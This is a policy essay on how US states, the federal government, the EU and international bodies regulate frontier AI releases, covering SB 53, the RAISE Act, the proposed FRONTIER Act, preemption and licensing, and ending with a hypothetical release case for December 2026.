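States have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress is still debating the issue. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

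The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment's survey of state bills (2025). Later amendments replaced this ban with publication and reporting duties close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among state bills that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

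That consensus is limited. A developer that promises little in its framework has little to comply with, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. The penalties are also small. At the rental price assumed earlier, $1 million rents 10,000 chips for about two days. Still, publication lets employees, journalists and courts compare what a company does with what it promised, which nobody could do while the promises were private or vague.

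Critics object that a few large states end up making rules for everyone. In testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*), Thierer argued that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate policy for the whole nation, because companies will have to follow the most aggressive rules. Voters in Ohio have no say in what California requires, yet a developer will rarely build a separate model for Ohio. The trade group CCIA also objects to the cost of state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

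The complaint about a patchwork of laws is much stronger for AI laws in general than for laws on frontier models. Most AI bills concern other subjects, and California's and New York's frontier laws are largely alike. On the panel, Schruers's example of conflicting rules was about websites that must verify a user's age but may not collect the information they need to do so.

The White House has opposed state AI legislation even when it resembles another state's law. Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a Utah bill, HB 286, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026, a White House office told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia later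 beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### The federal government

A national government has the best claim to decide about risks that cross state lines. It also has intelligence agencies that know how attackers work, and it can use secret information that no state or auditor will see. In the past year, the US government has used these advantages without passing a law on frontier models.

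Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 tried to limit state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are invalid to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can displace state law by announcement. That seems right about the order itself, since preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires a statute or a valid regulation. But threats can still lead states to weaken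 their laws, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

The administration then considered controlling releases itself. The National Law Review reports that in early May 2026, while officials were weighing mandatory clearance, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to drug review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

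By late May, officials had dropped the idea and drafted an executive order that ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance. It asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before other partners got them. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited AI executives to the signing, then cancelled it after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. President Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order with the access period cut to 30 days. Under this order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

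Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. If so, it had the main drawback of licensing, that the government could delay a release, without the published standards or deadlines that make a licence predictable. When Trump signed the June order, Adam Thierer called its "voluntarism" a fiction and warned that such open-ended arrangements give officials more ways to control AI.

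CAISI's testing is more clearly voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces the arrangement to the Biden administration and says the agreements concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI can tell a developer and the rest of the government what it finds, but it cannot block a model's release. The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is also voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly administration.

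### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for a federal statute is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a model's abilities, restrictions and risks when it releases the model, and reports serious safety incidents.
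- Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo a compliance audit every year.
- Very large developers also hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier judges whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

The bill would not require a licence. A developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding of such a risk. A verifier that found such a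 risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Under the bill, the Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then go to court. No other part of the federal government could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic lacked nearly all of these protections in June. An official might still cite a different ground, such as espionage, so the bill would narrow the power used in June but might not end it.

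The penalties would reach $10 million a day. A company that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million, which the largest developers could afford. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations a crime.

Obernolte says the bill he and Franklin proposed to set national rules for advanced AI will give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that follow a federal rule want assurance that states won't add their own, so much of the argument about the bill is about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law.

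### A floor or a ceiling

A federal floor lets states require more than federal law does but not less, while a ceiling stops them from requiring more. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year block. Fiefia said in December that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

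Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the bill. It would now bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, according to Trahan's office. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, even though states have already passed these laws and the clause refers to "new" obligations.

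On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, overriding state laws only where they are less protective. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

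A federal floor lets states keep rules that are more protective, so someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required a yearly audit and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within 24 hours but no audit. A court that compared the rules one by one would keep both the state's deadline and the federal audit. A court that compared the two laws as wholes might decide that the federal law was more protective and strike down the state's deadline. The federal law should specify which comparison to use, or companies will spend years litigating the question.

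Under a federal floor, a company can usually comply by following the strictest rule everywhere, so long as the rules don't contradict each other. That is expensive, and it gives the strictest state the influence Thierer objects to. But a ceiling would freeze the rules at whatever Congress managed to pass, and Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly. While nobody knows which rules work, a floor looks like the better choice, with federal law preempting state rules that directly conflict with it.

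Neither version is likely to become law soon. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026) reminds supporters of heavy regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also gained six governorships.

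### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and request access to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

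No American state has powers comparable to the EU's. The EU's influence also extends beyond its borders, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy the European Commission will often keep the change everywhere. Americans can fairly complain that they didn't elect the Commission, but it can answer that Europeans didn't elect the US Commerce Secretary, who cut off their access to a model in June.

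The Commission needs good information to use its powers effectively. LawAI lists incidents involving OpenAI's systems that regulators may not have learned about from the company. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The duty to report depends heavily on one disputed definition, so failing to report an incident does not necessarily violate that duty. A developer could also release a model late in Europe, or not at all, which would limit the Commission's influence over models available elsewhere.

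### International bodies

Only an international body could bind both American and Chinese developers. This matters because a government that restrains its own companies worries about helping its rival's companies. The two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The dialogue might help them explain an incident before either side mistakes it for an attack, but it sets no rules for releasing a model.

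Belfield has proposed a much stronger system, in which an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier models, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The plan gives governments a reason to join, and it relies on chips because inspectors can count them. But it would be much less effective against a country that can make its own chips than against those that depend on imports. It would also require the United States to let foreigners judge its domestic law.

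Such plans have little momentum. CSIS observes that international meetings have turned away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as more capable models draw attention back to the risks. A few governments could make a modest start by recognising each other's tests, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the same evaluation in Washington, London and Brussels.

### Licensing

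Usually, as under SB 53, a developer can release a model unless officials prove that it has broken a rule. A licence would instead require the developer to satisfy officials first. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of this kind. Sexton points to the long American history of checking products before sale, and says that catastrophes are still theoretical but the capabilities that could cause them are real.

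Anderljung and colleagues suggest that licences might be added to safety standards and reporting for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures are not enough. They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. *Certified Safe* goes further and would require approval both before a large training run and before release. Approval before training lets officials insist on protection against theft from the start. But officials can't test a model before it is trained, so they would have to rely mostly on the developer's plans and record.

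A working licence for release would need at least the following:

1. A rule on which models and which later changes need approval.
2. A level of acceptable risk, and an official with authority to judge it.
3. Tests that give similar results when different people run them.
4. A deadline, and a rule on what happens if the agency misses it.
5. Written reasons, and an appeal to someone independent.
6. Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend approval.

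Governments already know how to write most of these rules. Developing the tests is harder, and even a clear definition of acceptable risk doesn't help much without them. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, for example, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree tenfold about the probability of a catastrophe, and no current test would show which was right.

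Imperfect tests would also make the agency reject many safe models. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and the tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. In an average year the agency would hold back 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of the models it held would be safe. Leaving aside its running costs, the agency would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe one ($1.9 / 0.8$). That condition is easy to meet for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but not for one whose worst likely effect is more spam.

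The second objection is delay. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application. If reviews of AI models took that long, open-weight models would match a new model's abilities about six months before its approval. But approval doesn't have to work this way. A company that wants to test a drug on people can generally begin 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA objects. Similarly, companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the merger must go to court. A similar waiting period for frontier models would give officials time to act without letting them stop a release by doing nothing. However, they would have to decide quickly, with fewer experts than the developer has.

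Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. An agency that knows less than a developer has to rely on the developer's staff, and its officials may hope to work for the developer later. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Large developers might also welcome a process that their smaller competitors can't afford. These dangers are real, but a government without a licensing agency can also be captured. A few executives stopped a voluntary order in one night in May, and officials bargained in private with one company in June. Published standards, independent testers, limits on officials' later jobs, and a licence requirement that covers only the few most capable models would all make capture harder.

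Opponents of licensing think voluntary testing can achieve much of what licensing would. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says that CAISI already has agreements with most frontier developers and can warn the government early. Voluntary testing works while developers cooperate, but it offers little protection against a developer that releases a model despite a bad result or never signs up. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) criticizes leaders for going back and forth between self-regulation and strict approval before release, and calls for a law that also gives users, creators and civil society a voice.

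With current tests, regulators running a general licensing system would probably approve and reject models on weak evidence. If developers instead had to notify the government and wait 30 days before deployment, and officials had a limited power to object, officials would need the same tests but would have to defend their use of them each time. Once testers had a measure they trusted for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the government could require full approval for that danger.

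### One release under the law in December 2026

In a hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco plans to offer a new model worldwide on 15 December 2026. The model is above every compute threshold, and the company earns enough to fall under California's heavier duties. The model passes the company's own tests, but an outside auditor concludes that the safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate. California's attorney general objects publicly, and the European Commission sends a request for information.

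| | Available powers | Can they stop the release by 15 December? |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Delay or cancel it | Yes |
| **Auditor** | Warn the board, resign, or publish if the contract allows | No |
| **California** | Seek fines if the company has broken the law | Probably not |
| **European Commission** | Demand information, evaluate the model, then seek restrictions in the EU | Very unlikely |
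| **CAISI** | Test and advise | No |
| **Commerce Department** | Require an export licence by letter | In practice yes, on disputed legal grounds |

Releasing a model over an auditor's objection would violate SB 53 if the company's published framework promises not to do so, but probably not if the framework only promises to "consider" outside views. The attorney general could also act if the company described its safeguards misleadingly. In either case, SB 53 provides for a fine after the violation. California might ask a judge to block the release under its general consumer protection law, but it would have to persuade the judge that this law covers the dispute. New York's law isn't yet in effect.

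The Commission's request does not suspend the release. The developer must answer truthfully, and the Commission can fine it for a false or incomplete reply. An evaluation would probably take months, and any restriction would apply only in the EU.

The Commerce Department could act the same day, with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. It wouldn't need the auditor's report, California's support or a finding under any AI law. The developer might then have to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did. A court might decide that the department had no such power, but only after the release date had passed.

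The FRONTIER Act would change this case if the developer were large enough to need a licensed verifier. A verifier who judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the release for 45 days while the company contested the finding. A verifier who thought only that the safeguards were too weak would have no such duty, and the release could go ahead. If the company published the weights on 15 December, an order issued the next morning could not recall them.
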